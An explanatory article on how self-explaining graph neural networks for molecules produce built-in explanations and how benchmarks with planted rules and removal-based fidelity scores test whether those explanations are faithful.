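# Testing the built-in explanations of self-explaining molecular networks

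## What does a self-explaining molecular network claim to show?

Chemists use graph neural networks to predict from a molecule's structure whether it will, for example, damage DNA or pass from the blood into the brain. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, meaning a set of points connected by lines. For a molecule, the points are atoms and the lines are bonds. The predictions can be accurate, but they come without explanations, and a chemist deciding which compound to make next would like to know which part of the current one is causing the problem.

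A self-explaining network outputs an explanation as part of making its prediction. It marks the atoms or bonds that, according to its developers, the prediction depends on. (Papers also call these networks "self-explainable" or "self-interpretable", shortened to SE-GNN and SI-GNN.) The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then apply a post-hoc explainer, a separate method that estimates what a prediction depends on. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people generally consider built-in explanations more trustworthy. The case for that view depends on how these networks pass information.

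### From atoms to a prediction

The network starts from a list of bonds and a list of atoms. Each atom has a vector of numbers that records its features, such as which element it is. The network then works in rounds, or layers. In each layer it computes a new vector for every atom from the atom's old vector and the old vectors of its neighbours:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = q\left(h_v^{(l)},\ \{h_u^{(l)} : u \text{ shares a bond with } v\}\right)$$

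Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of atom $v$ after $l$ layers, and $q$ is a function that the network learns during training. This procedure is called message passing.

Nitromethane is small enough to work through by hand. Without its hydrogens, it has four atoms: a nitrogen bonded to one carbon and two oxygens. In this example, each atom has a vector of three counts (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen), and $q$ is a simple rule that adds the neighbours' vectors to the atom's own.

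| Atom | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 4, 4) |
| Each oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |

After one layer, the carbon's vector contains information about the nitrogen bonded to it. After two, it also contains information about oxygen, even though the carbon isn't bonded to any oxygen. Real networks use learned functions instead of addition and much longer vectors instead of the three counts, but information still travels one bond further per layer. After the last layer, the network sums or averages the atom vectors into a single vector for the molecule and uses it to compute the prediction. By then the carbon's vector also describes the atoms around it, which complicates any explanation that consists of a list of atoms.

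### The extractor and the classifier

A self-explaining network splits the job in two. An extractor $e$ takes the whole molecule $G$ and returns a part of it, the explanation. A classifier $g$ takes the explanation and returns the prediction:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

Everything in the molecule outside the explanation is the complement.

The extractor is usually a graph neural network. It runs message passing over the full molecule, takes the vectors of the two atoms at the ends of each bond, and feeds them to a small network that outputs a relevance score between 0 and 1. Some designs score atoms instead of bonds. To turn the scores into a subgraph, developers keep either everything that scores above a threshold or a fixed number or share of the top scorers. If the extractor gives nitromethane's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds scores of 0.95 and 0.92, and the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.40, a threshold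 of 0.5 keeps both nitrogen–oxygen bonds, which together make up the nitro group. A rule that keeps the top 40 percent of bonds keeps only one of the three, so it leaves out half of the group. The subgraph a chemist sees therefore depends partly on the chosen cutoff. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, used a threshold of 0.5 for one design and 0.9 for another.

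In several designs, the classifier receives the whole molecule with each bond weighted by its score, and only the human reader sees a clean separation between the explanation and the rest of the molecule.

Most interpretable graph networks choose their subgraph with some form of attention, meaning learned weights on parts of the input, according to Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*. Five such subgraph selectors recur in the tests:

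- GISST, from Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, scores each bond directly from the raw features of its two atoms, without message passing. It scores the features too.
- GSAT, from Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, drops bonds at random during training and keeps each one with a probability equal to its score. Its extractor and classifier share one network except for the last layers.
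- SMGNN, from Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, combines GSAT's extractor with GISST's penalty on size.
- DIR, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, keeps a fixed fraction of the bonds. In training it pairs each selected part with complements from other graphs, and penalises errors that vary with the complement.
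- RAGE, from Luong, Da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization*, trains in two nested loops. The inner loop fits the classifier to the current scores, and the outer loop adjusts the extractor by how well that classifier does on data held back from it.

Other designs explain a prediction by comparing the molecule with learned prototypes. *ProtGNN* (2021) compresses the whole molecule into one vector and measures its similarity to a fixed number of prototypes for each class. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues explain in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) that PIGNN makes the comparison atom by atom. Both networks then report the parts of the molecule that match the prototypes best. Concept-based networks first translate the input into concepts that people can interpret, then predict from those concepts alone through a simple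 layer, such as a weighted sum with few non-zero weights.

### What training rewards

The subgraph selectors share a general objective. Training minimises

$$\text{prediction error of } g(e(G))\ +\ \beta \times \text{penalty on } e(G)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty the extractor could return the entire molecule every time, which would be safe and useless.

GISST and SMGNN penalise size: the average relevance score, plus a term meant to push scores towards 0 or 1. GSAT penalises information. A bond with score $p$ costs

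$$p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

which is zero when $p$ equals a preset value $r$. Miao and colleagues set $r$ to 0.7 by default. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 then costs nothing, a score of 1 costs 0.36 and a score of 0 costs 1.20. Bonds that do nothing for the prediction therefore drift towards 0.7 instead of 0, and still reach the classifier in about seven of every ten training passes. A GSAT score of 0.7 looks like a strong endorsement and means roughly "nothing to report".

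Azzolin and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under ideal conditions, the GISST and GSAT losses are lowest exactly when the extractor returns as its explanation the smallest subgraph that yields the same label as the whole graph. The proof assumes that the network always predicts correctly, that the classifier would label any graph correctly, and that every score is at one of its two extremes.

Even an ideal network shows only a minimal piece of the molecule that is enough for the classifier to give its answer. For a rule such as "contains a nitro group", that piece is what a chemist would want, but for other rules it can reveal little about the rule. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has at least one bond, and another whether every atom has a bond. When both answer yes, any single bond is a smallest explanation for either answer, so a reader cannot tell from the explanation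 which rule the classifier uses.

### The argument for trusting the explanation

Lin and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in 2020. Because inherently interpretable models produce explanations as part of training, they wrote, the explanations are "those that the model actually used in its computation". Spelled out for an extractor and a classifier, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The classifier receives the explanation and nothing else.
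2. The prediction depends only on what the classifier receives.
3. So everything the prediction depends on is in the explanation.
4. So a person who looks at the explanation is looking at the reasons for the prediction.

Self-explaining networks are appealing because the explanation is a step in the computation, whereas a post-hoc explainer has to estimate how a finished model works. Luong and colleagues state that, in RAGE, feeding the explanation to the network "guarantees that no information outside of the explanation is used for prediction".

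Step 2 is true by construction. The premise that the classifier receives nothing else is a claim about how the network is built, and it can be false. The nitromethane example gives reason to doubt it, because an atom's vector soon contains information about other atoms. If such vectors or low-scoring bonds reach the classifier, they leak information from the complement.

The move from step 3 to step 4 needs a further, unstated premise that the choice of subgraph carries no hidden message. The extractor works on the whole molecule, and nothing in $f(G) = g(e(G))$ prevents it from detecting a toxic group and then passing on some harmless atom that training has turned into a code for "toxic". The explanation would then be degenerate, because it would leave out the reason for the prediction even though it was all the classifier received. This seems the deeper of the two problems, because a better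 connection between extractor and classifier would not remove it.

### What counts as a good explanation

Suppose a network predicts that a compound is mutagenic, meaning it causes DNA mutations, and highlights a nitro group attached to a system of carbon rings. The highlighted group might be a good explanation for any of four reasons.

An explanation is *plausible* if it matches what should matter according to people or a known rule, so plausibility can be judged without knowing anything about the network. For example, chemists associate nitro groups with mutagenicity, and Miao and colleagues followed earlier work in counting nitro and amino groups as the correct explanation for mutagenic molecules.

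An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the network used to reach the prediction. If the network responds to the number of rings, an explanation that highlights the nitro group is plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights the rings is faithful, though it may seem odd to a chemist, and it would then be a useful warning about the network. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong prediction.

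Researchers usually test faithfulness through two narrower properties. The nitro group is *sufficient* if the network still predicts "mutagenic" when the rest of the molecule changes. It is *necessary* if altering or removing it, while keeping the rest, changes the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) measure both properties using the share $\Delta$ of many altered copies of a molecule that receive a different label. If the copies differ only outside the explanation, the degree of sufficiency is $e^{-\Delta}$. If they differ only within the explanation, the degree of necessity is $1 - e^{-\Delta}$. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero whenever either one is zero.

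An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary, even when the network works correctly. Suppose a network correctly applies the rule "mutagenic if there is a nitro group" to a molecule with two separate nitro groups. An explanation that highlights one group is fully sufficient, but its necessity is zero because the other group still triggers the prediction when the highlighted one is removed. Its degree of faithfulness is therefore also zero. The training penalty favours this explanation over one that includes both groups because it is smaller. A low score on such a test can therefore result from the molecule's structure, which evaluators should check before they attribute the score to a fault in the network.

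### Two small sets of molecules

Researchers in this area often use two collections of real compounds. MUTAG has 188 compounds, averaging about 18 atoms each, with labels for mutagenicity. BBBP has 2,039 compounds, averaging 24 atoms each, with labels for whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, the lining of blood vessels that keeps many substances out of the brain. Christiansen and colleagues give these counts.

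The BBBP and MUTAG datasets are both small for this purpose. Christiansen and colleagues set aside a tenth of each for testing, about 204 compounds for BBBP and 19 for MUTAG, so a single MUTAG molecule changes a test score by about five percentage points. All the MUTAG compounds are also aromatic or heteroaromatic nitro compounds, with the nitro group on a ring system. The presence of a nitro group therefore cannot separate the mutagenic compounds from the others, even if it looks sensible when a network highlights one.

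The name MUTAG also causes confusion because some papers, including the 2026 paper by Azzolin and colleagues, use it for a different dataset, Mutagenicity. That dataset has 4,337 molecules labeled for mutagenic effect in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, so results on it deserve more weight than results on the 188 molecules in MUTAG.

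## Do the highlighted atoms match a rule planted in the data?

For most real properties, nobody knows for certain which atoms an explanation should highlight. Researchers therefore label every molecule by a rule they choose, such as "contains a benzene ring", so they know which atoms decide each label. If a self-explaining network has learned the rule and its explanations are faithful, those atoms should get the highest relevance scores. The comparison tests both conditions at once, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which one failed.

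### How to plant a rule

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, built sixteen tasks of this kind from ZINC, a public database of purchasable molecules. They imagined a protein that binds a molecule only if the molecule satisfies a rule, and proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a rule. Theirs joined up to four chemical fragments with "and", "or" and "no", for example "fluoride and carbonyl" (a fluorine atom, and a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen).
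2. Search each molecule for the fragments and label it "binds" if it satisfies the rule.
3. Mark the atoms that belong to the fragments. These are the planted motif.
4. Train a network on the labels, without showing it the marks.
5. Compare the score of each atom with the marks, on molecules held back from training.

The choice of molecules matters as much as the rule. If nearly every molecule with a carbonyl also contained a fluoride, a network could ignore the fluoride and still predict well. McCloskey and colleagues therefore drew 1,200 molecules for each of the four combinations: both fragments, only fluoride, only carbonyl, and neither. A network that relied on the carbonyl alone would mislabel every molecule with a carbonyl and no fluoride, so its accuracy could not exceed 75 percent.

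### Scoring the match

The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For explanations, it is the probability that a randomly chosen marked bond has a higher relevance score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half.

Take 1-nitropropane, a chain of three carbons with a nitro group at one end. Without hydrogens it has five bonds, and the rule "contains a nitro group" marks two of them. Suppose an extractor gives these scores:

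| Bond | Marked | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen–oxygen, first | yes | 0.95 |
| Nitrogen–oxygen, second | yes | 0.60 |
| Carbon–nitrogen | no | 0.70 |
| Carbon–carbon, nearer the nitrogen | no | 0.30 |
| Carbon–carbon, farther away | no | 0.20 |

Pairing each of the two marked bonds with each of the three unmarked bonds gives six pairs. The first nitrogen–oxygen bond scores higher than all three unmarked bonds. The second scores higher than two of them but lower than the third, the carbon–nitrogen bond.

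$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{3 + 2}{2 \times 3} \approx 0.83$$

A perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give 0.5 on average, and a ranking that is exactly upside down gives 0.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the five scores were 0.75, 0.72, 0.73, 0.71 and 0.70, it would still be 0.83, although the extractor would barely distinguish one bond from another. The measure therefore needs no threshold, but it reveals little about what a chemist sees with a threshold applied. McCloskey and colleagues show a molecule in which the six atoms of a marked ring score 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and the next atom scores 0.03. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but a cutoff of 0.1 would highlight only three of the ring's six atoms.

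A molecule with two benzene rings has more than one correct answer. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, called this redundant evidence. As *GNNInterpreter* (2022) summarises it, an explanation can look weaker than it is when evaluators compare it with only one of several correct answers. The common remedy is to calculate the AUROC against the first ring, the second ring and both together, and keep the highest value.

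Rules that require a fragment to be absent are harder to check. McCloskey and colleagues used a method whose scores can be negative, so they could check whether a forbidden fragment counted against binding. An extractor's scores run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.9 for a forbidden fragment indicates that the fragment matters, but not whether it counts for or against binding.

### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | Graphs | What decides the label | What counts as correct |
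|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 synthetic graphs | which of two shapes is attached | the shape |
| 3MR | 3,152 molecules | a three-membered ring | the ring |
| BENZENE | 12,000 molecules | a benzene ring | the ring |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 molecules | a laboratory test | nitro and amino groups |
| Fragment logic | 1,200 molecules per combination | a combination of fragments | the fragments |
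| B-XAIC | 50,000 molecules | seven structural rules | the atoms and bonds in the pattern |

Each graph in BA-2Motifs is a random tree with a small shape attached, either a ring of five points or a "house", which is a square with a triangle on top. The graphs do not represent molecules.

Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, made the 3MR and benzene benchmarks from 50,000 ZINC molecules. For each, they took molecules that contain the relevant ring and added an equal number of randomly chosen molecules without it. This balances only the label. Molecules with a benzene ring probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as their total number of aromatic atoms, and a network can use any of those differences.

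Mutagenicity often appears alongside these datasets, but nobody planted a rule in its data. The marked atoms are those that chemists believe cause the effect, so a match is evidence only that an explanation is plausible. The version in the table has marks for two kinds of toxic fragment, whereas Rao and colleagues used a larger set of 6,506 compounds and marked 46 kinds.

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, turned four of the McCloskey rules into a public test suite. The rules range in complexity from "benzene" to "amine and ether and benzene". Their study and that of Rao and colleagues mainly scored post-hoc explainers, and the closest thing to a built-in explanation in either is the attention weights of one type of network.

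*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) describes the largest of these benchmarks, which has 50,000 molecules sampled from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. The molecules average about 35 atoms. Three of the seven tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and any halogen. Two involve larger patterns: indole, which is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen, and PAINS, a list of structures that tend to cause false alarms in laboratory screens. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

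B-XAIC also evaluates explanations for molecules that lack the motif. If a molecule contains no boron, there is nothing to mark and AUROC is undefined. Proszewska and colleagues reason that no atom should then stand out, so they check for outliers. A score counts as an outlier if it lies above or below the range of the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that range. The explanation gets 1 if there are no outliers and 0 otherwise.

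This test catches an extractor that singles out one atom in a molecule where none should stand out, but it misses cruder failures. If half the atoms score 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the middle range is so wide that no atom counts as an outlier, so an explanation that highlights half the molecule passes.

### How self-explaining networks score

The most useful recent figures come from the 2026 paper by Tai and colleagues. They reused networks that Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained for *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. Each combination of design and dataset had ten networks, which differed only in the random seed that sets the starting values. Besides GSAT and SMGNN, they scored GAT, which uses attention weights as relevance scores and has no penalty on the explanation, and CAL, which tries to separate causes from mere correlations by swapping complements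 between graphs during training. The table gives the mean explanation AUROC in percent and the spread across seeds.

| Network | BA-2Motifs | 3MR | BENZENE | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 97.3 ± 0.7 | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 91.7 ± 6.0 |
| CAL | 98.6 ± 1.3 | 96.3 ± 1.6 | 77.6 ± 3.1 | 96.4 ± 1.4 |
| SMGNN | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 97.0 ± 0.8 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 98.1 ± 0.4 |
| GSAT | 99.3 ± 0.5 | 98.4 ± 0.3 | 90.7 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.3 |

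On three of the four datasets, most scores are above 96, so the designs are hard to tell apart. On BENZENE they differ by 13 points, and GSAT scores highest.

GSAT ranks the bonds in BA-2Motifs almost perfectly, but other figures in the same paper show that it also gives high scores to bonds outside the attached shape. Its relevance scores average 0.74 over all the bonds in a graph, and the shape makes up only about a fifth of those bonds. Even if every bond in the shape scored 1, the rest would have to average about 0.67. A reader who applied a threshold of 0.5 could therefore end up looking at most of the graph.

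SMGNN's results on BA-2Motifs are odder. Its accuracy averages 95.5 percent across ten seeds, with a spread of 12.5 points. Since no run can exceed 100 percent, at least one must have fallen below 84. The explanation scores vary so little that every run must have scored above 98. So at least one network picked out the correct shape almost perfectly but got about a sixth or more of the labels wrong. An extractor can evidently find the motif even when the classifier uses it poorly.

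CAL has a similar gap in its design. Tai and colleagues point out that the classifier behind CAL's final prediction effectively receives the whole graph, yet CAL's AUROC on Mutagenicity is 96.4. This is possible because AUROC compares only the extractor's scores with the marks and doesn't involve the classifier.

B-XAIC adds less than its size would suggest because it has yet to test a built-in explanation. Proszewska and colleagues included only one network that they class as inherently interpretable, ProtGNN. They applied post-hoc explainers to it, as they did to ordinary networks, and didn't score the molecular parts that ProtGNN itself reports as matches to its prototypes. The best combination for atoms averaged an AUROC of 0.74 where the motif was present and passed the outlier test 64 percent of the time where it was absent. Those results reflect the post-hoc explainer at least as much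 as the network.

### When the network has learned a different rule

All these scores compare an explanation with the planted rule, which may differ from the rule the network uses. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for explanations, notes that it isn't always clear whether a model used the marked answer in its decisions.

McCloskey and colleagues found that a network can predict labels almost perfectly even when the explanations of its predictions are much less accurate. They trained two types of ordinary graph network on their sixteen rules and scored the atoms with integrated gradients, a post-hoc explainer that adds up how the prediction responds as the input changes from a blank molecule to the real one. The AUROC for the labels was at least 0.98 in all but one case. The AUROC for the explanations was close to 1 for simple rules such as "naphthalene" but between 0.6 and 0.8 for many of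 the complex ones. For "primary amine and ether and phenyl" it was 0.7 for one type of network and 0.6 for the other.

Either the explainer was wrong about the networks, or the networks had learned something other than the planted rule. To find out which, the researchers altered the atoms that had unexpectedly high scores. One molecule with an amine, an ether and a phenyl ring had a predicted binding probability of 0.97, and the explainer highlighted atoms elsewhere in its rings. The researchers changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its predicted probability dropped to 0.20. In a molecule from another task, they changed a carbonyl that the rule didn't mention, and the prediction fell from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one such molecule for every rule on which the explanations had scored poorly.

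The networks had learned to rely on features that happen to occur alongside the fragments in ZINC. The explanations scored badly because they correctly identified those features.

The researchers then tried a rule that chemists might propose for a real protein, the adrenaline receptor ADRB2, requiring a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain that ends in a charged amine. They relabelled an existing set of about 15,000 molecules by this rule and trained a network that ranked the held-out molecules perfectly. The explanation AUROC was 0.11, far worse than random, because the explainer consistently highlighted only the charged amine. When the researchers altered a binding molecule so that it broke the rule, the network still predicted binding with a probability of 0.995. Despite its low score, the explanation was an accurate warning that the network had not learned the full rule.

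*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) describes the same problem in models that are simpler than graph networks and work from lists of molecular fragments. These models make excellent predictions, but the highlighted atoms match the planted rule poorly, and the paper includes hand-made molecules that exploit the mismatch.

A network can also use just part of the planted motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined synthetic graphs with an attached house, and found that the square or the triangle inside the house predicts the label nearly as well as the whole. In BA-2Motifs the triangle is enough, because the alternative shape has none. Suppose that a network uses only the triangle, and that its explanation faithfully gives the triangle's three bonds a score of 1 and everything else 0. The house has six marked bonds. Three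 of them outscore every unmarked bond, and the other three tie with them, so the AUROC is

$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5}{6} = 0.75$$

A completely faithful explanation loses a quarter of the available score. Training makes this worse because the size penalty favors the smallest sufficient piece, while AUROC is highest when the whole motif is highlighted. The observed scores of about 99 suggest that the tested extractors do highlight the whole motif, which is reassuring about plausibility but a little surprising given the size penalty.

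A high score can also mislead. A network might learn the rule "at least five aromatic carbons" instead of "contains a benzene ring". For toluene, which is a benzene ring with one extra carbon attached, the explanation would highlight the ring under either rule, and the AUROC would be 1. But the network would wrongly predict a benzene ring in pyridine, whose ring has five aromatic carbons and a nitrogen. The explanation of toluene is faithful about which atoms matter, but it can't show which rule the network applies to them.

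An unfaithful explanation can also match the marked atoms. The extractor may select the motif because it correlates with the label, while the classifier relies on information that reaches it in some other way. A developer could also deliberately train a network to give plausible but false explanations. In both cases, the AUROC is high even though the explanation leaves out what the classifier uses.

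### How much does accuracy rule out?

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that a network with near-perfect accuracy on a well-balanced task must have learned something close to the planted rule. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues took a related precaution by scoring explanations only for the best tenth of their networks, all of which had a predictive performance above 95 percent. Proszewska and colleagues took the near-perfect performance of one network type, GIN, as a sign that it relied on appropriate chemistry.

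The reply is correct but incomplete. A network that uses some other cue makes a mistake whenever that cue disagrees with the rule, so a highly accurate network can't be using a cue that often disagrees. For a two-fragment rule, McCloskey and colleagues held back about 480 molecules. If a network labels all 480 correctly, one can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar molecules is below about 0.6 percent. This rules out crude shortcuts such as checking for only one of the two fragments.

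Accuracy on held-back molecules is evidence only about similar molecules, since the held-back and training molecules come from the same database and share its patterns. If chemists tend to put amines next to certain rings, the two will occur together in both sets, and even perfect accuracy won't show which one the network uses. McCloskey and colleagues balanced every combination of fragments in their rules and still found networks that had learned the wrong rule, because nobody can balance all the features that a rule leaves out. In a finite sample, some features will also correlate with the label by chance.

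A network's accuracy also doesn't determine how well its explanations match the planted rule. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that the match got worse late in training, and that the timing was unrelated to how well the network predicted new molecules. Either the networks began to rely on different cues while staying accurate, or the explainers became less reliable.

Accuracy isn't near perfect in several of the benchmarks. Tai and colleagues say their 2025 study verified that the marks in all four of their datasets agree with how the networks decide. That is hard to accept without qualification for BENZENE, where GSAT gets only 91.5 percent of the labels right even though the presence of a benzene ring determines every label. The networks have two layers of message passing, and opposite atoms in a benzene ring are three bonds apart, so no single atom's vector covers the whole ring.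 This may partly explain the errors. A network that is wrong about one molecule in twelve isn't applying the rule exactly, so its explanation AUROC of 90.7 could reflect a flaw in the explanation, in the rule the network learned, or in both.

The B-XAIC results need even more care. Proszewska and colleagues write that GIN's F1 score, which combines missed positives and false alarms, exceeds 98 percent on every task, but their own results show about 93 percent for both PAINS and large rings. Only 5.5 percent of the molecules have a large ring, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 91.8 percent if the F1 score averages the two classes in proportion to their size. ProtGNN scored 91.6 percent on this task with each of three different networks inside it, which suggests that it learned nothing about ring size. GIN did only slightly better. If a network has not learned the planted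 rule, a faithful explanation of its predictions would not reflect that rule.

Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that a poor score on their benchmark may be the fault of either the explanation or the network. McCloskey and colleagues could tell which was at fault because they edited molecules by hand and checked whether the predictions changed. They also warned that the edited molecules must be chemically valid, because deleting an atom can leave an impossible molecule. The prediction may then change because the input is unrealistic.

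## What happens to the prediction when the highlighted atoms, or the others, are removed?

Removal tests need no planted rule. An evaluator deletes the highlighted atoms and bonds, runs the network again and records how much the prediction changes, then does the same with the rest of the molecule. If the explanation is faithful, deleting the highlighted part should change the prediction and deleting the rest should not. The method automates what McCloskey and colleagues did by hand. As they warned, many of the altered molecules are chemically impossible.

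### Three scores

Let $p(y \mid G)$ be the probability that the network gives to label $y$ when it receives the molecule $G$. Let $E$ be the explanation, $C$ the complement, and $y$ the label that the network predicts for the whole molecule. Two of the scores are called fidelity plus and fidelity minus:

$$\text{Fid}^+ = p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid C) \qquad\qquad \text{Fid}^- = p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid E)$$

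As *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) puts it, a higher Fid+ means a more necessary explanation and a lower Fid− a more sufficient one. The third score, unfaithfulness, also compares the whole molecule with the explanation alone, but it uses the probabilities of all the labels:

$$\text{Unf} = 1 - e^{-\text{KL}} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_{y} p(y \mid G)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid G)}{p(y \mid E)}$$

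KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Unf is 0 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 1 as the divergence grows.

Suppose a network highlights the nitro group of a compound that really is mutagenic, and gives these invented probabilities:

| Input | Mutagenic | Not mutagenic |
|---|---|---|
| Whole molecule | 0.90 | 0.10 |
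| Nitro group only | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Everything except the nitro group | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Fid+ is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and Fid− is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. For unfaithfulness,

$$\text{KL} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.106 - 0.069 = 0.037$$

so Unf is about 0.036. By all three scores, the nitro group is a good explanation.

Some researchers use a cruder version of fidelity that records only whether the network's answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With two classes, each molecule scores 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, Fid+ becomes 1 and Fid− becomes 0. A small difference in probability near 50 percent can flip the score. If the network gave the nitro group alone a probability of 0.51, Fid− would still be 0, but at 0.49 it would be 1. Unf would rise only from 0.30 to 0.32.

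*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) defines Fid+ as the effect of keeping only the explanation and Fid− as the effect of removing it, the reverse of their usual meanings. Readers therefore need to check the formulas before comparing scores across papers.

### Explanations against random subgraphs

Christiansen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind on self-explaining networks. They trained GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T, named after the image networks whose prototype layers they borrow. Two of the four datasets, BBBP and MUTAG, were molecular. The other two, BA-2Motifs and BAMultiShapes, were synthetic. In BAMultiShapes, the label depends on whether a graph contains exactly two of three attached shapes. They trained each network five times and used the cruder version of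 fidelity.

As a baseline, they also drew a random subgraph of the same size from the same graph for each explanation and calculated the same scores for it. An Unf of 0.15 means little by itself, but if random subgraphs also score 0.15, the explanation is no better than chance. The table gives the averages for the two molecular datasets, with the explanation's score first and the random subgraph's second.

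| Dataset | Network | Unf (lower is better) | Fid− (lower is better) | Fid+ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | GISST | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+T | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| BBBP | ProtGNN | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG | GISST | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
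| MUTAG | PIGNN+P | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+T | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.40 |
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |

The random subgraph does at least as well as the explanation in 7 of these 24 comparisons. On the synthetic graphs it does so in 8 of 18, excluding ProtGNN, which was too inaccurate there to be worth testing. This should almost never happen if the explanations are as faithful as the design is meant to make them.

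On BBBP, GISST's explanations do worse than random subgraphs on all three scores. One or two bad runs could account for the gap in Unf, because GISST's 0.22 has a standard deviation of 0.15 across the five runs. The gap in Fid+ is smaller, but the scores vary less across runs (0.16 ± 0.01 for GISST and 0.20 ± 0.03 for random subgraphs).

ProtGNN's perfect Unf on MUTAG has to be compared with the baseline, because random subgraphs also score 0.00. The network therefore gives almost the same probabilities whichever part of the molecule it receives. Its Fid− of 0.10 means that some labels still changed, and such small shifts in probability can change a label only if the two classes were almost equally probable to begin with.

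The clearest failure is on the synthetic graphs of BA-2Motifs. PIGNN+P labels every test graph correctly, but removing the highlighted part changes only 1 percent of its predictions. Keeping only that part changes 59 percent, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing randomly between the two labels. The highlighted part is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's predictions.

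Across the networks, Unf and Fid− are generally better than Fid+. By Christiansen and colleagues' own definitions, this means the networks are good at producing sufficient explanations, although they describe the explanations as necessary. One would also expect this pattern from molecules with redundant evidence, such as two nitro groups.

Post-hoc explainers also struggle to beat random selection. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022) compared several of them with random choices on nine real-world datasets and found that randomly chosen edges were about as faithful as the explainers' choices, and sometimes more so.

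### Unfamiliar inputs

Another possible reason for such results is known as the out-of-distribution objection. A network learns from whole molecules, but a removal test gives it fragments. Its predictions for fragments may be erratic, in which case the score reflects how the network handles unfamiliar inputs and is weak evidence about the explanation.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with the nitro group. As an explanation, the group has two bonds, far fewer than any molecule in the training data, so the network has never had to classify anything like it. *GInX-Eval* (2023) found direct evidence of the problem in a network whose vectors for the explanations of toxic molecules were closer to its vectors for non-toxic molecules than to those for toxic ones.

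Fid− makes a good explanation look insufficient if the network gives an odd answer for the explanation alone, and Fid+ makes a bad explanation look necessary if the network gives an odd answer for the complement.

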